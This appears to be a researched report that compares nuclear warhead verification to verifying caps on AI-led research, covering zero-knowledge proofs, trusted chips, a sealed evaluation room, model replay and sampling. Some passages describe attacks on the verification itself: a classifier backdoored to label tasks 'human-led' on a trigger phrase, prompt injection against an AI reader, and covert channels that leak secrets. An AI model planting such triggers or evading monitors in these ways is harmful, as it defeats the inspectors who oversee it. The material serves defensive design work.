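The method most similar to the physical one is the *computational zero-knowledge proof*, which concerns a calculation instead of an object. A laboratory would first give the inspector a commitment, the short fingerprint that fixes its records for the quarter. It would then run the agreed program on its own computers to compare its AI-led share with the cap, and produce a mathematical proof that records with that fingerprint give the answer "below". The inspector could check the proof without seeing the records.

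This would be attractive because the secret data would never enter a box that both parties had to trust, and the laboratory could not run a different program without invalidating the proof. But it requires a great deal of extra computing, especially when the calculation involves a large AI model.

Perry has applied the idea to records about warheads rather than to the warheads themselves. In his system, a country commits to its warhead records and then proves that they comply with a treaty. The proofs are zkSNARKs, which are short, quick to check and require no further exchange between the parties. The system combines hash functions, including a version of the Russian standard, GOST, so that each side can rely on one it trusts. Perry built a prototype and simulated the protocol, but has not yet extended it to treaties with more than two members.

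Other researchers use encryption that lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* applies this encryption to a neural network that evaluates warhead measurements. Kowitt and colleagues also cite a 2025 protocol from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with interactive zero-knowledge verification. Methods that encrypt a measurement after taking it still need a trustworthy detector. The Princeton group tried to avoid this problem by never recording the image.

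A proof about records has the same weakness, because it depends on the records being accurate. Perry's system can show that a country's list of warheads adds up to a permitted number, but inspectors still have to check whether the list matches what is in the bunkers. They could choose an entry at random and ask to see the warhead. But if the entry is about a researcher planning an experiment, inspectors may have only other records from the same laboratory to check it against.

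Computational proofs would be more useful for checking the claim that a laboratory uses a registered model, because running a model is a calculation. In principle, a laboratory could prove that a model with the registered fingerprint produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the weights. Output matching with DiFR requires someone to rerun the model, so the inspector needs a copy of it or a sealed place to keep one. A proof would remove that need, but it would cover only the outputs that the laboratory had committed to.

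## Getting both parties to trust the device

Methods that keep the secret out of the data still need a neutron source and detectors that both parties accept. Most information barriers also contain a computer that handles the secret directly. The host fears that a hidden transmitter would send the secret to the inspector, while the inspector fears that a hidden switch would turn the light green whatever is in the container. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser, who helped design the zero-knowledge neutron protocol, says that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

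### Two parties and one box

Certification covers everything the host needs to know before it lets the device near a warhead. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, describe the host's concerns as the safety and security of equipment in its facilities. They note that a barrier helps with these concerns but makes authentication harder. It hides the readings that would show the inspector whether the device is working. British Pugwash Group (2012) illustrates one safeguard, an opaque, grounded metal enclosure, which stops telltale electromagnetic signals from escaping but also stops the inspector from looking in.

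For the inspector, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, divide authentication into four checks:

- The design does what the parties agreed and nothing else.
- The tools that turned the design into chips and code added nothing.
- The finished device matches the design.
- Nobody changes how the device works while it is in use.

*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) adds the data to this list. The inspector also needs to know that the result came from that device within the agreed period, and that nobody altered it afterwards.

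The order in which people handle the device also matters, because whoever has it last could alter it. If the inspector brings it, the host will want to search it for a transmitter and could install a switch while doing so. If the host supplies it, the inspector will want to search it for a switch and could install a transmitter. After the measurement, the host may refuse to let anyone examine the device, because a component might still hold traces of the warhead's spectrum.

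Karpius and Williams, in *Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, assumed that a well-funded host would try to cheat and would have the device to itself for some time before the measurement. They expected any inspection beforehand to be brief and limited. During the measurement, the barrier hides most signs of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to get most of their confidence afterwards, when they can take the device apart because it no longer has to work. However, the host also has the most reason to refuse to let them do so at that point.

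### What the parties can do about it

The parties can begin by designing the device together, as Norway and the United Kingdom did. Hoibraten (2011) describes their device as simple and modular, and says that a barrier is only as good as the trust the parties place in it. The two countries recommend a joint specification covering the data to collect, the analysis and every aspect of the hardware and software. Such a specification makes it hard for either side to add an extra function to the design unnoticed, but it does not show that the finished device matches the design.

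Russian and American laboratories also examined each other's ideas. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes how a Russian weapons laboratory evaluated a processor that Sandia had developed for information barriers, then used the experience to develop its own. Neither country had to accept the other's processor unseen, but they ended up with two processors, and an inspection needs one that both accept. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the hardware of a single device and the program stored in it come from separate sources, which should make it harder for one supplier to rig both.

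Geelhood (2001) argued that authentication is possible only if all the hardware and software is open to inspection. The Norwegian-British team published its algorithm, which allowed Reistad and colleagues to find weaknesses in its peak fitting and its treatment of background radiation. But a host that intends to cheat can also study an open design to learn which radioactive source would confuse the device. Openness is also difficult with commercial components, whose makers often keep the designs secret. One American attribute system relied heavily on such components, and Karpius and Williams report that the components' unused functions became a problem because inspectors had to check whether any of them could affect the result.

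Karpius and Williams therefore wanted a device with as few functions as possible. They sketched a single circuit board that would count neutrons with basic logic chips and no software. It would calculate the isotope ratio using only the gamma rays between about 630 and 670 keV. They tried to remove all arithmetic with fractions, which needs a more complicated processor, but the ratio calculation wouldn't work without it. In a limited test, their short analysis program gave ratios comparable to those from an established program. But such a board can do only one job, so the parties would need to build and authenticate another board if they later wanted to check another attribute.

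Building several copies lets inspectors check the equipment even though the host refuses to release the used device. They choose one copy at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. Suppose the host delivers ten boxes and the inspectors can always recognise a rigged one when they take it apart. If they dismantle only one of the nine unused boxes, the host does best to rig five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance that a rigged box makes the measurement and the inspectors dismantle an honest one. The host's best chance of escaping detection falls to 13 per cent if they dismantle three and 10 per cent if they dismantle all nine. Building more copies would reduce it further.

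Random selection is probably the best of these remedies, because it lets inspectors examine a device thoroughly without touching one that has been exposed to secret information. It works only if nobody swaps or alters the chosen device before the measurement. Karpius and Williams also advise against examining the copies at the host's site, where the host could watch and learn which changes the inspectors would miss. They would like a device small enough for inspectors to carry away in a backpack.

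Between selection and use, the parties can seal the device and keep it in a store that neither can open alone. This shortens the time in which someone could tamper with it, but both parties must also trust the seals and locks, which are usually on the host's territory. Norway and the United Kingdom describe authenticating equipment and then maintaining custody of it as elaborate and time-consuming. Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* lists recent research on a further check, differential fuzz testing, which sends the same unusual inputs to two devices and compares their responses.

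Inspectors can also test the device on sources of known content. If they don't tell the host which source is in the container, the host can't pass the test just by operating the light by remote control. But Karpius and Williams point out that a rigged device could give correct results until it detected an isotope that none of the test sources contained. The host would put a little of that isotope in each decoy. Geelhood similarly objects that functional tests in general won't reveal a hidden feature unless someone supplies its trigger.

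### Ada or assembly code

To find a hidden trigger in software, inspectors have to know what the program does. A processor follows *machine code*, binary numbers that are very hard to read. Programmers can write in a high-level language such as Ada, which a program called a compiler translates into machine code. They can also write in *assembly code*, in which each line corresponds closely to one machine instruction. Subtracting the background from a peak might take one line in Ada and eight in assembly code on a small processor.

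The Norwegian-British team wrote its analysis program both ways, with the same mathematics and for the same device, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. In their 2015 paper, the partners did not say which was easier, and they promised detailed technical reports later that year.

Karpius and Williams clearly favoured assembly code because of the risk in the compiler. They cite a compiler written by the computer scientist Ken Thompson that secretly added a master password to a login program. It also recognised when someone was using it to compile a new compiler, and inserted the same trick there. Inspectors could have read every line of both programs without finding anything wrong. Assembly code needs only a simple translator, and because writing it is slow, programmers tend to keep it short. Ada has the advantage that more people can follow the calculation and notice an ordinary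 mistake. (Karpius and Williams themselves wrote their trial analysis in C++, another high-level language.)

The choice may matter less if inspectors can check the machine code directly. King, at the University of Kent, describes a method that compares two compiled programs and searches for a sequence of steps possible in one but not the other. It works on programs for AVR processors, the family that includes the chip in the Norwegian-British device. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment helped fund it. An American project, *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (2024), is looking for mathematical tools to prove that a device's program does its task, "no more and no less". Neither approach would have found the problems with peak fitting, because a program can follow a flawed specification perfectly.

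### The search for a simpler processor

Los Alamos demonstrated a prototype of the Trilateral Initiative's device, the AVNG, in June 1999, and Russian engineers later built a version. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes an arrangement that keeps the detectors and the threshold comparison entirely inside the barrier. The operator has access to the display, controls and power supply, and every signal that crosses the barrier goes through a circuit that blocks secret data. This design addresses the host's fears much better than the inspector's. The Initiative ended in 2002, and no treaty used the device.

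Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, count some 30 years of research on getting both parties to trust such equipment. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that it had not yet produced a successful device. For them, success means that the host allows measurements on secret items and the inspector has high confidence in the result. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics, and their survey of earlier devices shows why an inspector might be uneasy:

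| Device | Processor | Operating system or software |
|---|---|---|
| American cabinet for six attributes | Intel 386 and 486 | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| Its successor | A personal-computer chip, with a simple 8051 chip for the barrier | Windows XP, with custom software on the 8051 |
| TRIS | 586 | ROM-DOS |
| Norwegian-British device | ATmega 2560 | Custom |
| Kütt and Glaser's device | 6502 | Apple IIe's built-in software |

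The 6502 is a processor from the 1970s with 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that a processor this weak leaves very little room for a hidden program. They also think it implausible that anyone in the 1970s rigged it to defeat information barriers that nobody had yet designed.

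Their prototype is an Apple IIe home computer with two added circuit cards. One supplies high voltage to a sodium iodide detector, and the other measures the size of each pulse. The computer sorts the pulses into 256 channels, combines these into 12 energy bands and compares the bands with a template, much as TRIS does. The program is about 4,000 bytes of assembly code and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

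Each measurement collected 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes at the rate Kütt and Glaser expect in an inspection. They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source further from the detector and measured the pair 150 times. The computer clearly distinguished the two groups. Its spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern instrument, because the detector crystal limits the sharpness of the peaks more than the electronics do.

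This is good evidence that an old processor can do the calculation, but weaker evidence about warheads, because the test used no plutonium or uranium and no decoy designed to match the template. The template was also the average of all 150 cobalt measurements, and inspectors might not get that many measurements of a reference warhead.

The age argument doesn't cover the two added cards, which are new, and a rigged card could feed false pulses to an unaltered processor. Factories also still make the 6502, so a host could have a special version produced today. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the age of the chips or comparing X-ray images with the known circuit. Philippe and d'Errico warn that someone can alter hardware below the level of individual transistors, where such a comparison might miss the change.

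Even this small computer is too complicated to test in every possible condition. The number of combinations of values that its 1,500 bytes of working memory can hold has more than 3,600 digits. But it is simple enough for experts to read the whole program and study the whole chip. Some researchers have gone further and removed the processor from the barrier. Kowitt and colleagues' neutron device is one example, and *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an analog barrier for a system that detects explosives.

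### Why AI checks don't fit on such a chip

Checking AI research would take vastly more computing. If inspectors reran a model with 100 billion weights, each token would take roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 200 billion in all. The 6502 runs at a million cycles a second. Even at one operation per cycle, which is far faster than it can manage, a single token would take more than two days. The 300 tokens that DiFR needed to detect crudely compressed weights would take almost two years. The weights would also fill 100 gigabytes at one byte each, while the 6502 can address only 64 kilobytes.

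An old processor could add up the computing hours for 15,000 research tasks in seconds and compare the AI-led share with a cap. But it couldn't read the messages, code and plans to decide whether humans or AI led each task. Reading them takes people or a language model, and a language model needs modern chips with billions of transistors.

This removes the main advantage of the vintage design, that experts can examine everything. It also adds a place to hide a switch. Someone could train the model that classifies the tasks to label a task "human-led" whenever a certain harmless-looking phrase appears in the record. Since the laboratory writes the records, it could put the phrase wherever it liked. Inspectors can read 4,000 bytes of assembly code line by line, but they can't find such a rule by reading billions of weights. Test records would reveal it only if they happened to contain the phrase.

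Age is also a weaker reason to trust the chips used for AI verification. When engineers designed the 6502, nobody expected it to be used for sensitive measurements, but governments are already discussing AI verification while companies design the chips that would do it. Under an agreement between the United States and China, an inspector from one country might have to trust a processor designed in the other. Choosing chips at random from ordinary commercial stock would make it harder to rig a particular one, but it wouldn't help if the manufacturer had rigged them all.

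Nuclear researchers have also wanted more computing power. Negus, Goss and colleagues note in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (2024) that barriers usually need custom hardware and limit how much processing is possible. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues devised a way to put a barrier on commercial systems, but in *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification* they still say the central problem is building one that inspectors can authenticate.

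The American system with Windows XP suggests a partial solution for AI. A powerful computer could read the laboratory's records if a small chip, like the 8051 in that system, released only the agreed answer. This would help a great deal with certification but hardly at all with authentication, because if the host had rigged the computer to output "below", the chip would pass that answer on.

For this reason, some AI verification researchers, including Cankaya and colleagues, have designed systems in which each party needs to trust only its own processor, rather than one that both parties trust. This is easiest for a calculation with one right answer, such as the fingerprint of a record. The inspector's chip can calculate the fingerprint itself, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on the host's result. The host's chip can also calculate it and block any message that differs, so the inspector's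 chip can't hide a secret in its message.

Custody is still a problem with separate chips. The inspector's chip would have to stay in the host's building for months, where the host might try to alter it. The host might never let the chip leave once it had handled secret records, so the inspector would have to rely on seals and spare copies to judge whether the host had altered it.

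## Checking AI work records in a sealed evaluation room

Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His 2026 design starts from the idea that each party trusts only its own processors, and extends it to a whole inspection system. It is the AI proposal closest to a nuclear information barrier, with a sealed room in the host's data centre in place of the box. Cankaya calls the document a working draft and invites experts to point out mistakes. No one appears to have built the complete system.

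### From the cable to the commitment

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent how to make a small model better at handling long documents. The agent reads earlier results, proposes an experiment that changes the order of the training data, and writes the code. At 10.14 the researcher replies "go ahead", and a minute later the agent starts the experiment on 64 chips. An inspector would want to know whether AI led this task and whether a person approved the run before it began.

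The agent's model runs on a *pod*, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. A passive splitter on each cable sends a copy of the light to a device called a network tap. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, so both parties can check it with a microscope. The copy contains the researcher's request, the agent's replies and the command that starts the experiment, mixed with everything else on the cable. The tap cuts all of this traffic into slices by a fixed rule and calculates a hash of each slice, without separating out the session.

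A hash that the inspector receives early is a *commitment* to the record, because nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. If the laboratory later changed the record so that the researcher appeared to have proposed the experiment, the record's hash would no longer match the one the inspector holds.

A commitment also hides the record, but only if the contents are hard to guess. An inspector who suspected that a short record read "approved by Dr Lee" could hash that phrase and compare the result with the commitment. For short records such as approvals, the laboratory would need to add a long random number to the record before hashing it and reveal the number only inside the room.

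The inspector gets the hashes, and the host keeps the readable records. Several checks prevent either party from abusing this exchange. The host recalculates each hash from its own copy of the traffic. It also converts the tap's light signal into an electrical one and back, and can forward it at a random moment, so that neither the light's exact colour nor its timing can carry a hidden message. Another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the inspector's device, which checks that the host hasn't changed it. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could hide information. Instead, each party records when the hashes arrive.

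The host then writes an index, or *manifest*, listing which hashes cover which items. Without one, the inspector would have to request long stretches of traffic and hope they contained complete sessions. The inspector doesn't have to trust the index, because the computers in the room can check it against the contents.

The cable tap recorded the researcher's "go ahead" only because she typed it to the agent. If she had approved the run in a separate messaging program, the tap would have missed her approval, and the laboratory would have to commit to that program's messages in some other way.

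### Inside the room

Months later, the inspector picks this session at random and sends a request for it into the room over a one-way link. The host supplies the matching records, the model and the technical details needed to rerun the session.

The room contains at least three small groups of computers. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Their parts and software come from different suppliers, which makes it less likely that they all have the same flaw. Splitters give them identical inputs, and each group then does the following:

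1. It hashes the supplied records and compares the results with the commitments.
2. It reassembles the session and checks it against the index.
3. It reruns the agent's model on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs.
4. It judges whether the session complies with the treaty.
5. It compares its verdict with those of the other groups.

If they agree, the verdict leaves through another pair of splitters, so both parties see the same message. If the session passes, the message might contain only the hashes the inspector asked about.

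A missing or altered record counts as a failed check. A rerun that gives a different output is ambiguous, because the technical details could be wrong, the equipment could be faulty, or the host could have used another model. If the groups disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves it to negotiators to decide how that investigation would work.

This design partly solves the problem that a processor simple enough to inspect is far too slow to run a large model. Each party has a small computer that it trusts, which supervises a fast one that it doesn't. The small computer passes the model and the input to the fast one but withholds the recorded output, so a rigged fast computer can match the record only by doing the calculation.

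That method doesn't work for the fourth step, because the question "did AI lead this task?" has no recorded answer. A rigged machine could therefore return "no" every time. The parties could catch the crudest rigging by mixing in test sessions whose answers they had already agreed on.

### What replay can prove

*Replay* is the rerun in the third step. A successful replay shows that a particular model, given a particular input, produces the recorded output. For an exact match, the host has to supply five details: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips were processing together. Cankaya says that only the number of requests changes from moment to moment while a model is in use, and that the host can log it as a single number. He has demonstrated exact replay on a small open model with four billion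 parameters, using software he had not yet optimized.

Other engineers remove the variation instead of recording it. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that accepts a model's results by default and reruns any that someone disputes. The system fixes the type of chip, its clock speed and the drivers, and its software gives the same result however many requests it handles at once. This makes replay simpler but gives the operator less freedom. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* notes that, for replay in general, laboratories may have to redesign their models and agent software to remove sources of variation, and must set aside chips for the reruns. Output matching with DiFR would tolerate small differences, but a dishonest host could hide information in them.

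An agent's session also includes material that the model didn't produce, such as search results and readings from earlier experiments. Replay treats this material as input, so it can show that the agent responded to the readings as recorded, but not that the readings were correct.

For the long-document session, replay gives useful evidence about who wrote the plan. The plan first appears in the model's output and is not in anything the researcher had typed. If the laboratory later claimed that she had planned the experiment herself, the record would contradict that claim.

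The room provides much weaker evidence that a person led a task than that AI did. If the researcher's first message had contained the whole plan, replay would have treated it as input, even if she had copied it from another model. This is a problem for a cap on AI-led work, because a laboratory accused of breaking the cap needs to show that people led.

| Question about the session | What could answer it |
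|---|---|
| Did the registered model write this plan in reply to this request? | Replay |
| Did the approval come before the run? | The order in which the commitments arrived |
| Does the code do what the plan describes? | Running the code, and judging the result |
| Did AI lead the task? | Judging the session by the coding rule |
| Did the researcher think about the plan before approving it? | Nothing in the record |

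Replaying the session doesn't rerun the experiment, because the experiment ran on 64 other chips. Chips training a model exchange far more data than chips answering requests, so to cover the experiment, Cankaya's proposal would need either a monitored boundary around the whole training cluster or much faster taps, which would probably record only random samples.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking part of a training run. It divides the model's layers into blocks and hashes the values that pass between them. The checker picks a block and a range of training steps. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the stored values, and rerunning the block shows whether the calculation was correct. But the rerun happens in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. *AViD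 Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, notes that this protection requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer and is weak against sophisticated physical attacks. It is also generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Rival governments would probably not accept it as their only safeguard.

### A reader that forgets

Someone or something still has to interpret the session. If the coding rule depends on whether a person changed the agent's plan, the session looks AI-led, with human approval. But if the researcher had written "go ahead, but try it on fewer documents first", a reader would have to decide whether that changed the plan or only its size.

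Human inspectors could make such judgments well, but they would remember what they had read. A language model comes close to the inspector in Brookhaven's thought experiment, whose memory could be erased. Reading a document doesn't change the model's weights, and the computer holds the text only in working memory, which can be cleared. The parties could build the model's computers without disks and cut the power after each audit, much as the American attribute cabinet lost its data when someone opened a door.

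The host might want proof that nothing remained. Cankaya describes a method in which a computer fills its memory with random data and must then return randomly chosen parts of it within a time limit. It can do this only if the random data have replaced what was there before. He estimates that this takes tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its disks. He proposes the method for the host's servers, but it would suit the evaluation room too.

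The evidence that such a reader would be reliable is thin. Cankaya cites three related systems:

- Hausenloy and Li had the AI model Claude examine measurements such as power use and temperature to tell training from inference and estimate a model's size.
- Clio, an Anthropic tool, summarises how customers use Claude. It has detected coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately keeps it from triggering enforcement automatically.
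- Agentic Witnessing uses an AI auditor that reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

The draft gives no accuracy figures for any of the three, and none was built to decide who led a piece of research. The closest real trial is Anthropic's index, for which Claude models rated the company's own tasks. These examples show that a model can read such records and return a short answer, but not how often the answer would be wrong, especially if the laboratory had written the records to mislead the model.

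Cankaya lists resistance to deception as an open problem. One danger is *prompt injection*, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model reading it. Filtering out instructions would be difficult because the record of an agent session consists largely of instructions to a model.

The parties would also have to decide whether to use one reader or several. If all three groups of computers run the same model in exactly the same way, they should always agree, but they will also make the same mistakes. If each party brings its own model, a flaw in one is less likely to decide the result, but the models will often disagree even without tampering. If they disagreed on one session in twenty, a sample of 300 would leave about 15 without a verdict, each needing investigation. A single openly published reader seems more practical, provided both parties can test it thoroughly beforehand.

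### How many sessions to check

Reading every session would be expensive, so the inspector relies on a sample. If a share p of all records breaks the rule, the chance that n random checks find no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 300 checks with no violation, the inspector can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the records break the rule.

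The total number of records hardly matters. Three hundred checks give the same assurance for a million records as for a billion, so monitoring a large laboratory this way costs little more than monitoring a small one. But the inspector may care about one particular record, such as the session in which an agent launched a dangerous experiment. Sampling is very unlikely to find it:

| Checks, all passed | Upper limit on the bad share, at 95% confidence | Chance of having checked one particular record in a million |
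|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding that record, the inspector would have to check 950,000 of the million.

The inspector can improve the odds of catching large runs by choosing records in proportion to the computing time they used. With 300 such draws, the chance of including a session whose run used 1 per cent of the quarter's computing is about 95 per cent. The parties could also agree to check all of the largest runs. Neither approach helps the inspector find a short session that used little computing but in which an agent thought of an important new training method.

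These figures hold only if every check of a bad record detects the problem. If the reader recognises only 80 per cent of violations, the limit after 300 clean checks rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent. The calculation also works only for rules that every record must obey, such as "a person approved each large run". A cap on AI's share of research permits many AI-led sessions, so the inspector has to estimate the share. If 26 per cent of 300 sampled sessions are AI-led, the true share is probably between 21 and 31 per cent, so the inspector can't tell whether the laboratory has exceeded a cap of 30 per cent. With 3,000 sessions, the range narrows to between about 24 and 28 per cent.

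Cankaya doesn't expect an inspection to catch every violation. He adopts a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a party that wants to keep its cheating secret is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it expects to gain. The model is reasonable for a violation that a laboratory would have to repeat thousands of times, but much less reassuring if one undetected session could be worth more than the penalty.

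Requiring the host to keep its records adds some deterrence. The inspector can request an old session years later, when better software may detect a trick that the earlier program missed, so a laboratory would have to hide the trick from future software too. But each new program lets the inspector ask a new question about the records, and the answers to many narrow questions can reveal a secret that one answer would not. The host would therefore need the right to approve every program before it enters the room.

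### How much could leak

The inspector's computers handle readable records and model weights inside the host's building. The host has to worry about hidden signals, because a computer could in principle transmit data through radio waves, sound or its power supply. Cankaya thinks keeping such signals below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

If data can leave at only 1 kilobit per second, a model's weights are safe for practical purposes. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each make 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to send. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a physically low-bandwidth cable offers similar protection, since it can't carry out large amounts of data even if other security measures fail.

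A good idea takes up much less data. A description of a new training method might fit into 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits, and would leak out in 16 seconds. To stretch that to a year, the host would have to limit the leak to about one bit every 33 minutes. Cankaya therefore sets a far stricter standard for the evaluation room than for the ordinary servers, and warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there. The room may need only three racks of equipment, which makes it easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre. A company with many sites would have to either guard a room at each one or move sensitive records to a shared room.

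Because only sampled records enter the room, the inspector's computers would usually not receive the description of the new method. This protection disappears if the inspector can choose freely and the index shows which sessions look interesting. The parties could instead select records jointly. Each side commits to a secret random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which record to check. Neither side can steer the result, because each must choose its number before seeing the other's.

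The verdicts can leak information too. A rigged computer could disagree with the others so that no verdict appears, and Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit. He suggests that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate. They should also hide which records caused the faults. If the inspector's computer is allowed ten faults in a sample of 300 and the inspector sees where they occurred, their positions can carry about 60 bits.

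Releasing a single verdict for the whole quarter would reveal at most one bit, but if something was wrong, the inspector would not know where to look.

### Rerunning a model without the inspector's computers

The host could avoid much of this risk by supplying the replay machine. The inspector would not know what program the machine was running, but could use hashes to check that its inputs and outputs matched the commitments. The inspector could also limit how much data went in and how long the machine ran.

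These limits can help distinguish inference from training. Answering a long prompt requires a fixed model and a few megabytes of text, whereas a step in training a trillion-parameter model depends on everything the model has learned so far, which takes up several terabytes. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* relies on a property it calls compartmentalization, which inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. It argues that a data centre could not pass its tests during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to do so. If the argument is right, the method would support the claim that certain chips ran only inference, without requiring the host to show its secrets to a machine it distrusts. It would be almost no help in verifying a cap on AI-led research, because an agent planning experiments is doing ordinary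 inference.

Zero-knowledge proofs would also keep the records with the host, and they could cover more kinds of claim. Cankaya suggests they might eventually replace the sealed room, once they require little enough computation. His estimates of that computation use zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip could run the model on that text in well under a second, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long.

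Sampling makes this manageable. One chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 chips that sets aside 100 of them, or 0.05 per cent, for proofs. Those 100 chips could check about 11,000 of some 17 billion daily requests. If all the proofs succeeded, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rule. For a model 100 times larger, he expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation, based on how zkLLM's computation grew with model size. This is a long extrapolation from a 13-billion-parameter model.

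Such proofs have other limits when used for replay. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips round decimals at each step, so the proved output can differ slightly from the real one. Systems such as zkLLM hide the model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers, and a laboratory may consider that a trade secret.

Neither limit would matter much if the proof covered the reader instead of the agent. The parties could agree on a published reader that used whole numbers from the start. The laboratory would run it on its committed records and prove that its output was "human-led", so no inspector's computer would need to enter the building to read them. At zkLLM's measured speed, reading a session of 400,000 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 44 chip-hours, so 300 sessions would occupy 18 chips for a month. The true figure would be higher, because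 the work per token grows with the length of the text and zkLLM's measurement covered only 2,048 tokens at a time. A 13-billion-parameter model may also be a poor judge of research. Even so, a large laboratory could probably devote ten or a hundred times as much computing to the task.

| Method | Who handles the readable records | What it could check | Computing needed | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
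| Replay on machines the inspector trusts | Both parties' computers, inside the room | Which model produced an output, and what the session means | Roughly the original amount for each sampled record, or more with slow software | Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on a small model |
| Replay on machines the host trusts | The host alone | Whether the work was inference or large-scale training | Similar | Published protocols |
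| Zero-knowledge proofs | The host alone | Any agreed calculation, including a fixed reader's verdict | More than a thousand times the original | Proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model on short texts |

Proofs about training are further from use. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, dispute the common view that such proofs are impractical at the largest scale. They note that rules based on the amount of computation used in training currently rely on companies' own reports. A proof could replace those reports and show how a model was trained, but not whether people or AI decided to train it that way.

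### Pilots without results so far

Amodo, the engineering firm testing DiFR and network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips, is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. These are most of the physical parts that Cankaya's design needs. The firm has asked companies and governments which claims they most want to verify, because some tools can verify only one claim.

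Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the separate site where a team tries to defeat such equipment. The first set-up uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each and tests three claims. The institute that hosts the site writes the test plan, and Lucid doesn't see it in advance. Before the tests begin, the parties agree on how to publish the results, so that Lucid can't hide a failure.

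Neither Amodo nor Lucid appears to have published results from these pilots yet. Sixteen chips are enough to find out whether an attacker can defeat a device, but not how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating across hundreds of thousands of chips. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Small pilots can only partly test whether verification would stay within those limits.

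Lucid Computing is also preparing a trial of a simpler method that needs no replay. It would divide a data centre into pods just large enough to run current models, limit each pod's connection to 1 gigabit per second and assign requests to pods at random. Lucid estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. An AI system produced that estimate, and nobody has yet built the method or tried to defeat it. The method could be quick to deploy and would expose few secrets, but it would not restrict research agents working in the pods.

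Amodo and Lucid give example claims about inference, registered models and approved training code. None of these requires a judgment about who led a piece of research, so the pilots could succeed and still leave the AI reader untested. A laboratory could test such a reader now, without taps or sealed rooms. It could take a few hundred old sessions, have independent researchers label them, let another team rewrite some to mislead the reader, and publish how often the reader was wrong.

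## Making sure the right items, and all of them, are inspected

A sealed evaluation room can only cover the records that reach it, just as a detector can only measure the container in front of it. If the host presents the wrong item or leaves some out, even a perfect device will produce a correct result that doesn't settle the inspector's question. Norway and Britain ran three exercises on this part of an inspection between 2008 and 2010, and other groups have run more since.

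### The first warhead

The *initialisation problem* is the difficulty of knowing that the first item, or the reference item, is what the host says it is. Delegates from 12 countries without nuclear weapons discussed it at a workshop in London in December 2011. The organisers' report, the UK-Norway Initiative's *The UK*, describes the problem as how an inspector can be sure that a box said to hold a warhead does hold one.

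Measurements alone can't show that an item is a real warhead. A plain plutonium cylinder can pass attribute tests, and comparing an item with a reference item only helps if the reference is genuine. The inspector therefore needs some reason other than measurements to trust the first reference item.

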